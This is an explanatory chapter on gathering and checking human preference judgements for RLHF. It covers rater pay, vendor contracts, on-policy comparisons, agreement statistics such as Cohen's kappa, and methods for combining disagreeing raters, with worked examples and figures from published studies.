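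Raters who pass a test on the first day may not apply the same standard in week five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists drift in raters' labels among the common sources of error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. In a calibration task, raters judge examples whose labels the team has already agreed on, so the team can correct misunderstandings before they affect a whole batch.

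### Pay and the move to experts

The early raters mostly judged whether a chatbot's answer was helpful and well put. According to 凤凰网, models trained on these scores became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much professional work. Programming, where code can be tested automatically, was an exception. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write rubrics for judging such work. Mercor, which started as a recruiting site for engineers, switched to supplying these professionals when AI developers kept asking for them.

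Pay now depends enormously on who the rater is.

| Work | Hourly pay | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Mercor's summary of the market |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor, from three job sites |
| Lawyers on Mercor | $60–150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Average on Mercor | $111 | Mercor's website |
| Doctors on Mercor | $110–250 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | Recruiters' advertisements |

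All but the last row come from Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI. The $400 is from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor has an interest in making the work look lucrative, and advertised rates may differ from what workers actually earn. An Italian lawyer said his legal assignments start at about $80 an hour, which fits the advertised range. Some pay is much lower. One company offered Swedish-speaking labellers at least 26 euros an hour, while workers on LinkedIn reported pay as low as 3 euros.

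Mercor's chief executive claims that labs want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, cites a *TIME* estimate that each major lab spends about $1 billion a year on human-made training data. This figure is best treated as an order of magnitude, because Lu's article is on a recruiting company's blog and the estimate covers much more than preference comparisons.

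### Working conditions and quality

Rating work can pay well by the hour and still be unsteady. 凤凰网 describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her previous work to automation. Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, each of which took hours. Two days later the project stopped, and within days a supervisor said it was cancelled. She signed her next offer on a Sunday evening, and a training call was scheduled for 45 minutes later. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid that this job would disappear too.

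A communications specialist told bianet that the client on her project sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that took longer. Meanwhile, the number of workers on the project tripled.

Suppose a task pays $10 and should take ten minutes, which works out at $60 an hour. A rater who spends another ten minutes checking a suspicious claim earns $30 an hour, or nothing if the platform withholds pay for overruns. Meanwhile, a colleague who skips the check keeps the full rate. The instructions may tell raters to look things up, but the pay tells them not to. Fluent wrong answers benefit most, because their errors are the ones that take time to find. (Some raters under this pressure hand the task to a chatbot.)

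When a project triples its workforce, two of every three raters are new, and they will make mistakes that the others have stopped making. Meta's annotators worked more efficiently as they became familiar with the tasks, and a team loses that advantage each time it replaces its annotators.

All this is a reason to expect worse data, but there is little direct evidence. Both articles report workers' descriptions of their conditions, and neither measured the quality of their judgements. A team could test the effect cheaply by giving some raters a strict time limit and others none, then comparing how many planted factual errors each group catches. Until there is better evidence, paying by the hour seems safer. Raters would then not earn more by working faster, and the team could treat unusual speed as a reason to check a rater's work.

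### A typical contract

Lambert writes that finding a data vendor, like getting scarce computer chips, is easier if you know someone. Vendors have trouble organising enough skilled people, so they favour customers that have large budgets or are well known. They often discount the first batches so that a team will keep buying. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that the default terms may forbid a customer from publishing the data.

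After signing the contract, the team and the vendor agree on the instructions and the schedule. Experts in mathematics or programming need to be booked weeks ahead. If the team later decides its model isn't ready, it can't simply ask for a delay, because the vendor has already planned where those experts will work next.

In Lambert's example, a small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The team spends the first weeks on calibration, reading the data to find instructions that raters understood differently than it intended, and revising them. It should expect to throw out a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

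This only works if the team can train on each delivery as it arrives and measure the result. Otherwise, it has no useful corrections to send back, and the vendor keeps producing data with the same faults. A team doing this for the first time may reach the last weeks with no improvement and still have to collect comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a final model.

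Buying human-written demonstrations is less urgent than collecting preference comparisons, because a good answer to a prompt remains good whichever model later imitates it. A preference comparison is about two particular responses, and the model that wrote them may soon be out of date.

### Why the judgements must follow the model

In reinforcement learning, *on-policy* data strictly means data from the policy as it is at the moment of the update. Nobody can collect human judgements that fast. Lambert explains that, for preference data, the term means more loosely that the responses come from the current family of models, usually from a recent version of the one in training.

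Suppose the raters compared answers from an older model that often went off topic. A reward model trained on those comparisons learns to score relevant answers higher. The new model's answers are always relevant, but it makes mistakes such as suggesting aspirin to someone whose stomach already hurts from ibuprofen. Hardly any of the old comparisons were decided by a mistake like that, so the reward model's scores for it are close to guesses, and training will push the new model towards whatever happens to score well.

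Collecting more of the old comparisons may not help, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A reward model usually can't reproduce people's judgements perfectly, so it ends up most accurate on the kind of responses in its data. As the policy changes, it produces fewer responses of that kind. Training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses. A theoretical analysis in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds that comparisons closer to the policy's own output can reduce this mismatch, though it gives no rule for how many to collect.

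### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta's team built its schedule around this problem. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different versions of the model. They delivered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. Nearly half came in the final three batches.

While the first batches were coming in, the team began training its reward models on public datasets. It then trained five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to V5, and gathered new comparisons on the latest version before each round. Because both the new model and the previous one wrote responses, the same comparisons also showed whether the new one had become worse.

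The team kept the older public comparisons, trained its reward models on them alongside the new ones, and found that this did no harm. V3 learned only from V2's best responses and became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by including the best responses from all earlier versions. Over the six rounds described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also trained its reward model on all the preference data it had, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

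As the responses improved, they also became harder to compare, and annotators marked many more pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure". The final helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choice in 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs they had marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of the near-ties, where guessing would give 50%. A late comparison can cost as much as an early one but teach the reward model less. Meta responded partly by asking annotators for harder prompts as the project went on.

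Meta changed the amount of data, the prompts and the training method along the way, so none of this is a controlled test of fresh data against old. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct comparison in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained three models by DPO, either on their own responses or on responses from a public dataset, and used the same preference model to choose the winners in both cases. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers, after adjusting for length.

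| Starting model | Before | After training on public responses | After training on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr after a round on public responses | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from public ones, but Zephyr at first gained more from the public ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model needs variety first, because its own responses may not include any very good ones, and benefits from on-policy data later. Zephyr's second round fits that account well. No people made the judgements, so the experiment can't show how human raters would have affected the result. Still, a new team could reasonably start with public data and save the money for human comparisons until the model's own responses are worth comparing.

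### Reusing a reward model

A team might try to avoid all this by downloading a reward model somebody else has trained. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *RewardBench 2* by training the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, using PPO with each of 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and DPO on comparable data raised that to 60.3. PPO with reward models that matched the policy did about as well as DPO, even though those reward models' own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

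Results dropped sharply when the researchers used reward models they had built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though some of these had top benchmark scores. Llama 3.1 Instruct is closely related to Tulu, since both started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Reward models built from the right starting point also did badly if their comparisons came from a different mix of prompts, but the effect was smaller.

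Lambert, one of the paper's authors, cites it as evidence for on-policy data, but the evidence is indirect. Malik and colleagues varied the reward model's base model and the prompts in its data, but didn't isolate the effect of who had written the responses. Their findings do support their practical advice to copy the recipe of a good reward model and train a new one from the policy's own lineage, instead of using the existing one.

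The same mismatch matters much less when a reward model only picks among finished answers. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. Later work also found that reward models could help models from other families. In *CodeScaler* (2026), a reward model for program code chose the best of eight attempts at contest problems, raising a Llama model's success rate from 15.9% to 21.8%. In *MASPRM* (2025), a reward model trained on the work of Qwen agents guided a search by Llama agents without retraining. It improved their accuracy by 8.7 to 13.0 points over a search that relied on the agents' own probabilities.

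This is probably because the policy would have written all eight answers anyway, which limits the harm from choosing a bad one. Training can amplify the reward model's errors and move the policy far from anything it used to write. Neither of the later studies trained a policy across families, so they don't overturn the warning from *RewardBench 2*.

### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants 10,000 usable comparisons, each with judgements from three raters, and a judgement takes five minutes. That is 30,000 judgements, or 2,500 hours. Now suppose it discards 20% of what it collects, for instance 40% of the first two weekly batches and 10% of the other four. To finish with 10,000 comparisons it has to collect 12,500, which takes 3,125 hours. In general,

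$$\text{wages} = \frac{n \times k \times t \times w}{1-d}$$

where $n$ is the number of usable comparisons, $k$ the raters per comparison, $t$ the hours per judgement, $w$ the hourly wage and $d$ the share discarded.

| Hourly wage | Nothing discarded | 20% discarded |
|---|---|---|
| $31 (average AI trainer) | $77,500 | $96,875 |
| $111 (average on Mercor) | $277,500 | $346,875 |
| $400 (advertised attorney rate) | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |

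At $111 an hour, each usable comparison costs about $35. Using one rater instead of three would cut that to under $12, but the team would not know how often its raters disagree.

These figures cover only wages, and the vendor adds its own charge. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out over $4 million a day and takes in revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year. If both rates hold all year, workers receive roughly 73 cents of each dollar the vendor takes in, and the work in the middle row of the table would cost about $475,000. That is close to Lambert's small contract, but the margin is a rough guess and the match may be luck. The team's own time and the raters' training would cost extra.

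About 26 people could do the work in six weeks at 20 hours a week, and each would make about 1,400 judgements. A single careless rater would therefore judge more than a tenth of the comparisons.

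## Checking whether the judgements are consistent

A careless choice looks the same in the data as a careful one, so a team can't find a careless rater by reading through the comparisons. The team has to build checks into the work before rating starts.

### Checks to build into the work

A *gold item* is a test item with a known answer, mixed in with the real ones. For the ibuprofen question, a team could pair answer A with a recipe for lentil soup, and a rater who chose the soup would clearly not be reading. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two responses were from 1 to 5, and some pairs contained the same response twice. Those pairs got a 5 in 46 of 48 judgements. Gold items catch people who click at random, but they have to be easy, because a debatable one would penalise raters who merely disagree with the team. A perfect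 score therefore shows little more than that the rater was paying attention.

*Repeated items* go back to the same rater after a gap. They don't need a known answer, so they can also test hard cases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of AI answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). They kept their preference 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The second figure rests on 29 pairs and could easily be chance. Some of the changes may have been to a tie, since the form also allowed "about the same". But consistency may have been easier here because people judged answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted, and because the researchers had picked pairs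 with substantial differences.

If a rater chooses A with probability $p$ each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.8$ this comes to 68%. A rater who repeats a choice 68% of the time may therefore have a fairly clear preference but choose against it one time in five.

Showing raters the same pair again can also distinguish two cases that a reward model can't. In the first group, each rater chooses A 73% of the time. In the second, 73% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. Two different raters agree roughly 60% of the time in either group, but when raters see the pair again, those in the first group repeat their choice roughly 60% of the time, while those in the second always do.

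*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. For the team in the worked budget, repeating 5% means about 1,900 extra judgements, or $17,000 in wages at $111 an hour. Each rater would get about 72 repeats, enough to measure a consistency of 68% to within 11 percentage points. With only 20 repeats, the margin is 20 points, which is too wide to tell an ordinary rater from someone tossing a coin.

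*Reworded items* ask for the same judgement in different words, and are harder to write than they look. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?", which fails because the second question adds a requirement. Showing each version to different raters saves money, but then a difference in their answers may come from the raters rather than the wording.

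*Swapped order* means showing the same two responses in reverse order. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), people judged 15 pairs and then the same 15 reversed, and the researchers calculated each person's share of biased choices. An average across raters can hide this bias. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons whose average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so the raters as a group favoured neither position. The average would be the same if half of them leaned towards the first response and half towards the second. Swapping a repeated item tests order and memory together, so a team should swap only half of its repeats and compare the two halves.

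*Overlap* means giving the same item to several raters. Published agreement rates are based on it, though it can't show which of two disagreeing raters is right.

In an *expert audit*, someone better qualified than the original raters judges a random sample again. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes something close to this. The researchers had 165 American crowd workers label texts from 14 earlier papers, and the workers matched the papers' human coders less often than those coders matched each other. An audit of 200 comparisons would estimate agreement to within about 7 percentage points. An audit can also catch a mistake that all the raters make, unless the expert makes it too.

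### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Some of it would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters chose independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

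Suppose two raters agree on 73 of 100 pairs, and each picks the first response about 60% of the time. By chance, both would pick the first response in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and the second in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so chance agreement is 52%. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.44, which means the raters achieved 44% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The same 73% can give very different kappas:

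| How often each rater picks the first response | Chance agreement | Kappa at 73% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.16 |

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) warns of this effect when one model wins most of the comparisons. If a team always shows the newer model's response first, and the newer model is much better, kappa can be low even though the raters are doing well. Randomizing the order keeps the share of wins for the first response near 50%, and kappa is then twice the raw agreement, minus 1.

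Kappa matters more for rare labels. If two raters each flag 5% of responses as harmful at random, they will agree on 90.5% of all responses. This raw agreement looks excellent even though kappa is 0.

Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters. A weighted kappa suits scales because it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, but it can also mislead. On a scale from −3 to 3, two raters who choose opposite winners (−1 and 1) are as far apart as two who choose the same winner with different strength (1 and 3), but only the first two would give a reward model contradictory data.

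How ties are counted can change the measured agreement even more than the choice of statistic. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas and could call them equal. Two people gave exactly the same verdict in 44% of cases, but agreement rises to 90% if a tie counts as compatible with either winner.

### Published agreement rates

The best-known RLHF papers all give some figure for agreement, but they compare different people on different tasks.

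| Study | Whose judgements | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers with one another | Summaries of Reddit posts | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Labellers with one another | Summaries of news articles | 66.9% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Labellers who made the training data | Responses to varied instructions | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Labellers who made none of it | Responses to varied instructions | 77.3% |
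| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | Replies in conversation | About 63% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | The three closest raters on each item | Responses on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks | Weighted kappa of 0.89 |

Agreement depends on how different the responses are, and anyone can raise it by pairing good responses with terrible ones, so it would be a mistake to rank the datasets by the last column. The Anthropic figure compares the people who designed the task with people who had been given little guidance, so it is more like an audit than a measure of overlap. InstructGPT's second group agreed with each other more often than the first group did, even though only the first group had passed a screening test. This is some evidence against the idea that screening raises agreement, although the two groups may have judged different responses.

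The highest figure, HelpSteer3's 0.89, was calculated after the data had been filtered. Three to five people judged each item. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most, then dropped the item if those three were still more than two points apart. They say this filtering contributed to the high figure. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three that agreed most would produce perfect agreement from random choices. The real raters did better than that, since the team also recruited specialists and removed poor performers. Papers that publish a kappa calculated after filtering should also give the figure from before it.

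A reward model can predict raters' choices more often than the raters agree with each other, although people sometimes treat that agreement rate as the highest accuracy a model could reach. If 84% of raters would choose A on every pair, two of them agree only 73% of the time, but a model that always predicts A is right 84% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Even if labellers agree with each other at a similar rate, that doesn't show that the models have nothing left to learn.

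### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether an answer reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, given months apart, were often barely related. People with no real opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and such an answer is called a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is an opinion that someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, people choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die.

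The researchers looked for both in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked with AI models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

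Both medians probably make raters look less consistent than they are. The paper's main count for PRISM has 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%. The 56% seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, described in an appendix. Pairs were matched by prompt, so the replies could differ. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies as well as identical prompts, and a rater who gives different scores to different replies may be judging them correctly. In the larger pool, the share of inconsistent pairs stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were loosely alike or identical, as one would expect if the replies explained most of the differences in scores.

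The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In a later analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of those pairs did differ in harmfulness. Under their definitions, the rater in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

The other three pairs are better evidence, because the two prompts in each asked for the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The group's average also changed with the wording, from 80 to 65. On two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters gave scores that far apart.

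For the strictest test, the researchers kept only the PRISM cases in which one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, two scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these 44 cases by what seemed to have gone wrong.

| Diagnosis | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | An ordinary reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
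| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The greeting is a good example of how little a single score can mean. But the table can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The greeting alone yields three pairs of scores, so one rater may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes. The diagnoses are also interpretations, since a rater who moved the slider carelessly could have left the same scores. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it, so their finding that all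 18 greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes mostly follows from how they sorted them.

Their most quoted result is that removing the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Most people's scores varied less within themes, which suggests that the scores had some structure. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

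Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient and doesn't just add random noise. But their measure rates a person who scores everything about self-harm near 100 as more consistent than one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions. Removing the less consistent people could therefore make the verdicts stricter without making them more accurate. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the researchers simulated panels of five, the verdict changed on 17 prompts if only the more consistent half voted and on 11 if only the less consistent half did, and they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

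They discuss several replies to their argument. One is that a better statistical model of rater noise could account for the problem. They respond that answers with no preference behind them need different treatment from answers that depend on the wording, even if both look like noise. Another reply is that errors average out over enough judgements. This is true of random errors, but no amount of averaging will remove a wording effect that shifts the whole group by 15 points.

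Raters' inattention is a simpler explanation, and it could account for many of the 44 cases, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. The researchers point out that inconsistencies also appear among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and the type of content. They answer the objection that checks cost too much by proposing the small share of repeats described above. They accept that human preferences may matter less as developers use more automatic rewards, but they expect safety training and evaluation to keep relying on those preferences.

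They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data developers use, or whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They didn't train one. Both datasets consist of scores, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons, and a rater whose scores drift by 20 points may still pick the same answer every time. The 68% from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that choices between two answers are unstable too, but that study had only ten people.

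One of their results is useful whatever the cause. Age, education, politics and personality told them almost nothing about who would be inconsistent in PluriHarms. If the same is true elsewhere, a team can't solve the problem when it recruits, and has to measure consistency during the work. (What to do with an unreliable rater's answers, and with real differences in values, depends on how the team combines judgements.)

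### When high agreement misleads

Suppose all three raters of the ibuprofen pair overlook the problem with aspirin and choose answer B. Agreement is 100%, and they would probably choose B again next week. Overlap and repeats both measure whether an answer is stable, but a mistake caused by the instructions, or by something most people don't know, can also be very stable.

Raters can also be consistent while using different criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. Each of them would pass every repeat test. If most of a project's raters want comfort, they will also agree with one another, and the reward model will learn to give comforting answers high scores for helpfulness. A team can find this out by asking 10 or 20 raters to explain how they chose. On a large project, it can also look for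 items on which two groups of raters disagree even though they agree on similar items.

Raters who use a chatbot to do their work are a newer problem, and they can make the agreement statistics look better. The two AI judges in *Distill, Debate, Discover* gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. Suppose honest raters agree on 70% of pairs, and a third of the raters start copying the verdicts of the same chatbot. In one pair of raters in nine, both are then copying, so they agree automatically. If the chatbot agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, overall agreement rises to about 73%, and the team may wrongly credit its new instructions for the increase.

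The most recent evidence on how often this happens is *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them. About 31 of the 44 had found AI-generated answers despite taking precautions, such as warnings or attention checks. Nine respondents admitted to using AI for parts of the survey itself.

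These are shares of researchers. For workers, Velutharambath and colleagues cite two estimates. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 30% to 40% used a language model to produce text, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, admitted to using one for open-ended questions. The second estimate is probably the best guide available, though it relies on self-reports, so the true share could well be higher. But it concerns written answers, and a rater who only has to click on the better response has less reason to ask a chatbot, at least when the responses are short.

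A click is also much harder to investigate. Researchers in the survey most often relied on an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work to spot AI use, and a click has no writing style to examine. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues banned the use of language models and asked raters to explain each choice in one or two sentences. Reviewers can check those explanations, though a chatbot can write them too. It might work better to include a few gold items that popular chatbots get wrong and attentive people get right. The team could also run its comparisons through those chatbots and look for raters who agree with one of them far more often than other raters do.

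## Combining judgements when raters disagree

Careful raters who understand the instructions still disagree. If two of them choose answer A and a third chooses answer B, the team has to turn those three choices into training data. The right way to do that depends on why the third rater chose B.

### Error, ambiguity and values

The third rater may have made a mistake, such as overlooking the aspirin in the ibuprofen example.

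Raters may also disagree because they read the question differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so a rater could defend either year.

Raters may also agree on the facts and the question but want different things, for instance when a user asks a chatbot to take sides in a political dispute. Many such differences are ordinary. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 100 disagreements from each of two datasets, in which raters differed over layout, taste, and which of two refusals was better.

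A team can take a sample of disagreements back to the raters and see what resolves them.

| What ends the disagreement | Likely cause | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out something a rater missed | Error | Correct the label, or let more reliable raters outvote it |
| Adding a missing detail to the prompt | Ambiguity | Clarify the prompt, or accept an answer for each reading |
| Neither | Different values or tastes | Decide whose preferences count, and how much |

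The team shouldn't tell raters how the others voted, or some will change their answers just to fit in. This is too slow to do for every item, so the rest need a general rule.

### Majority vote

Suppose each of five raters is right 73% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.73^k\,0.27^{5-k} = 0.28 + 0.38 + 0.21 = 0.87$$

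A majority of three such raters would be right 82% of the time, and a majority of nine would be right 93% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, shows that adding independent raters makes the majority more accurate if each rater is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If most people get a question wrong, so that each rater is right 45% of the time, a majority of five is right only 41% of the time.

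When raters share mistakes, a majority of five is right less than 87% of the time. Suppose all raters have the same blind spot and are wrong on one pair in five, but each is right about 91% of the time on the other pairs. Each rater is still right 73% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right just under 80% of the time, and adding more raters with the same blind spot can't raise that above 80%.

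A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. If the team keeps all five judgements from a 3–2 split, the Bradley-Terry fit scores A about 0.41 higher than B, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. If it keeps only the winner, A has won every recorded comparison, just as it would after a unanimous vote, and those data no longer limit how far apart the scores can grow.

### Weighting raters by reliability

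A majority vote gives every rater the same influence. A team could give more to raters who do well on gold items, but those are too easy to show who judges hard cases well. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate reliability without any known answers:

1. Guess the right answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with those guesses to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of error.
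3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, so that reliable raters have more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the right answer to item $i$ is $t$ is

$$P(T_i = t \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is how common answer $t$ is overall, $y_{ij}$ is what rater $j$ answered, and $C^{(j)}_{t,k}$ is how often rater $j$ answers $k$ when the right answer is $t$. This table of error rates can reveal a rater's habits, such as calling everything a tie.

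Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and A and B are equally common. The 90% rater chooses A, and both 60% raters choose B. The weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A therefore has an 80% chance of being right, although it lost the vote.

The method assumes that every item has one right answer, so it can't distinguish mistakes from differences in values. Suppose a minority of raters agrees with the majority on half the pairs and consistently takes the other side on the rest. The method will estimate that these raters are right half the time, the same as people tossing coins, and will give their votes no weight.

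Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combined this estimate with DPO and called the result reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO). They dropped every pair whose most probable answer was a tie, then weighted the loss on each remaining pair by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big), \qquad s = 1 - H$$

where $H$ measures how divided the reliability-weighted vote was, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. The weighting is gentle, since the near-tie still counts more than half as much as the unanimous pair.

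They tested RGPO on helpfulness judgements from two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, some of them experts, and the HelpSteer2 set has 11,824 comparisons. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

| Starting model | Judgements | Before | After DPO | After DPO with RGPO |
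|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | MultiPref | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | HelpSteer2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MultiPref | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HelpSteer2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

Adding RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores across three training methods and two benchmarks. The other four, all for Qwen, fell slightly. Even with RGPO, Qwen trained on HelpSteer2 ended up worse than before any training.

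It's less clear that the gains come from knowing which raters are reliable. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so it also trained on fewer and clearer pairs. When Huang and colleagues dropped the pairs that raters had felt least confident about, Llama's score on the other benchmark, Arena-Hard, rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain. Weighting pairs by agreement without estimating reliability didn't help, with a score of 42.5%. Dropping the pairs with the closest votes while treating all raters alike would settle the question, but neither test did this.

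HelpSteer2 gives another reason for doubt. The dataset doesn't record who made each judgement, so the researchers treated each position in the list of judgements as a separate rater. They estimated reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70 for these six "raters" and take this range as a sign of real differences. But each position could include judgements from many people, and RGPO still helped.

### When a minority cares more

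Weighting raters by reliability does not help when nobody is mistaken. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. A wins the vote, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives it a score 0.41 higher than B's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the best policy gives A 98% of the time. Yet the average value of B across raters is 0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A.

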